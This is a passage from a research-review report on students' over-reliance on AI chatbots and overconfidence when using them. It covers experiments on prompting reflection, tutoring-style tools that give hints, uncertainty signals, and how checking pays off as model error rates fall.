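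The kind of thinking a prompt demands also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and combining the two was no better. But people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a school that decided by asking students would probably choose the less effective kind.

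These experiments are stronger evidence for the effort explanation than any comparison between training trials can be, because the researchers changed people's effort directly. They are also consistent with Tao and colleagues' result from requiring written reasons. None of these experiments shows whether people keep making the effort after the requirement ends.

Students can doubt AI without making the effort to check it. Dziubanovska and Maslii, in *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students' Interactions with AI-Generated Content*, surveyed 210 economics students in Ukraine, who also took a critical-thinking test. Students who said they checked AI's information more often scored higher (a correlation of 0.59). When the analysis adjusted for checking and for asking teachers or classmates, students with more doubts were less likely to be among the top scorers (odds ratio 0.77).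 The students reported their own habits, and the model was only moderately accurate at identifying top scorers, but the result suggests that lessons should give doubtful students a way to act on their doubts.

### Feeling sure

People check less when they already feel sure, and AI seems to make them surer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence rose from 65% without ChatGPT to 77% with it, although about half its answers were wrong. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* describes an experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research that used questions an AI was likely to get wrong. People admitted nearly half the time that they didn't know when they worked without AI, but most accepted its suggestion when they had it. Their confidence rose sharply with AI, but their accuracy did not.

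AI literacy may not correct this. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland had 246 people use AI on 20 problems from the American law school entrance test. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, participants scored three points more than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their scores less accurately, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates. A second study with 452 people had similar results. Most participants sent only one prompt per problem.

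The study provides little evidence about the effect of teaching AI literacy, because the summary describes the AI-literate participants as people who considered themselves literate. Among the new engineering students in Louisville, self-ratings had almost no relation to test scores. People who rate themselves highly on AI may rate themselves highly on everything, including the law test. The study is better evidence that feeling knowledgeable about AI does not help people notice how well they are doing with it.

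Experience does not seem to protect students either. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The more routinely students used generative AI, the less they reported reflecting on their own understanding (standardised coefficient −0.66) and thinking critically (−0.41) in their coursework. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. These links were about as strong among experienced AI users as among less experienced ones, and among senior students as among junior ones. Students who were confident with computers, enjoyed technology and tolerated risk used AI more and reported less reflection as a result.

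Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which relying on AI weakens the habits that students need to use it well. Their survey results fit that idea, but they also fit the possibility that students who dislike reflecting turn to AI more. Splitting the 299 students into groups left little statistical power to detect differences between the groups, so the survey cannot rule out some benefit from experience. One of the paper's confidence intervals does not contain its own estimate, so the exact figures should be read with caution.

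Overconfidence could explain why some lessons backfire. Students who finished the Estonian text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, though their judgement had not measurably improved. But most of this evidence is correlational or self-reported, and no trial has lowered students' confidence and then tested whether they checked more. Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough to make students check. In a King's College London survey, reported in Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026), the vast majority of students had noticed problems in AI output, but fewer than half said they regularly checked it.

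### Changing the tool

If students rarely have the knowledge, effort and self-awareness to catch mistakes, a school could give them a tool that makes fewer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested such a tool with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise maths with ordinary ChatGPT, a tutoring version of it, or neither. They supplied the tutoring version with the correct solutions, and it gave hints instead of answers. Students had four 90-minute practice sessions on different topics, then took tests without AI. The Hechinger Report gives the results from the first draft of the paper.

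| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% more | No difference |

Ordinary ChatGPT got only half the problems right. Its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42% of the time. Students often just asked it for the answer. Those who used it did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better on the test when they had not.

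The tutoring version prevented the harm without any lesson on AI. It differed from ordinary ChatGPT both in giving hints and in making them correct, so the trial cannot show which difference prevented the harm. Students who used it did no better on the test than students who practised alone. Bastani and colleagues did not measure whether students noticed ChatGPT's errors, so the trial shows how a safer tool affected mathematics results but not how either tool affected students' judgement.

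Designers can also make a chatbot's mistakes easier to notice. Li and colleagues had found that learners missed most of the errors planted in a statistics chatbot, and in 2026 they tested two changes. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

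Constant uncertainty, like the general warning in the Estonian text, applies equally to right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and they mention that some learners stopped using the chatbot. A chatbot that expressed more uncertainty when its answer was more likely to be wrong would be far more useful, but it would need to estimate its own errors. The study was also a quasi-experiment, which weakens the comparison.

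Changing the tool works even for students who are tired, in a hurry or not interested, but it protects them only while they use that tool. Teachers can supply correct solutions only for exercises they set. Training could help students with any chatbot, but there is little evidence that its effects transfer.

Teachers can also change the task, whichever tool students use. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require a "decision log", in which students explain in 50 to 75 words why they did or didn't adopt each piece of AI output. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest having students write code with AI, then check, repair and adapt it without AI in a supervised session. Students who had accepted code they didn't understand would quickly find out. No single trial has compared a changed task, a changed tool and a training course, so any ranking of the three relies on results from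 different students and tests.

### When mistakes become rare

Newer models get far more school maths right than the ChatGPT of 2023 did, so the trade-off between checking their answers and trusting them is changing. The number of wrong answers a student accepts is the number of answers multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors the student misses. If a chatbot gets 20% of 1,000 answers wrong and the student misses half the errors, the student accepts 100 wrong answers. If a better model gets 2% wrong and the student, now less watchful, misses 90% of the errors, the student accepts 18.

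If a model makes a tenth as many errors, students will accept fewer of them even if they stop checking, provided they previously missed more than one in ten. Among the untrained groups covered so far in this report, only the engineering students judging physics solutions missed fewer than one in ten. A more accurate model therefore protects most students better than their own checking does.

Checking is also harder to justify when errors are rare. If a check takes three minutes and an undetected mistake wastes an hour, checking every answer saves time only when more than 5% are wrong, even if the check catches every mistake. At an error rate of 1%, a student would spend five hours checking to save one. Checking is then not worth the time for most questions, but it still makes sense when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in a dissertation or a decision about medicine.

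People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A student who has seen 50 good answers in a row may likewise miss an error in the next one.

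As models improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and students may trust the models with more difficult work. A better model also doesn't guarantee that students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different versions of the models.

Bastani and colleagues compare the problem to pilots' reliance on autopilot. According to The Hechinger Report, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they would still know how to fly when it failed. Pilots also practise in simulators, where failures are far more common than in the air. Lessons with planted errors could give students similar practice, since a good chatbot would make too few real errors for them to learn from.

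However, a test in which errors are common is a poor guide to how well students will spot rare ones. Half the solutions in the Estonian experiment were wrong, as were half the suggestions that Tao's students judged. Students who do well on such a test may still miss most of the errors of a chatbot that is wrong once in 50 answers, and no trial has yet tested trained students when errors are that rare.
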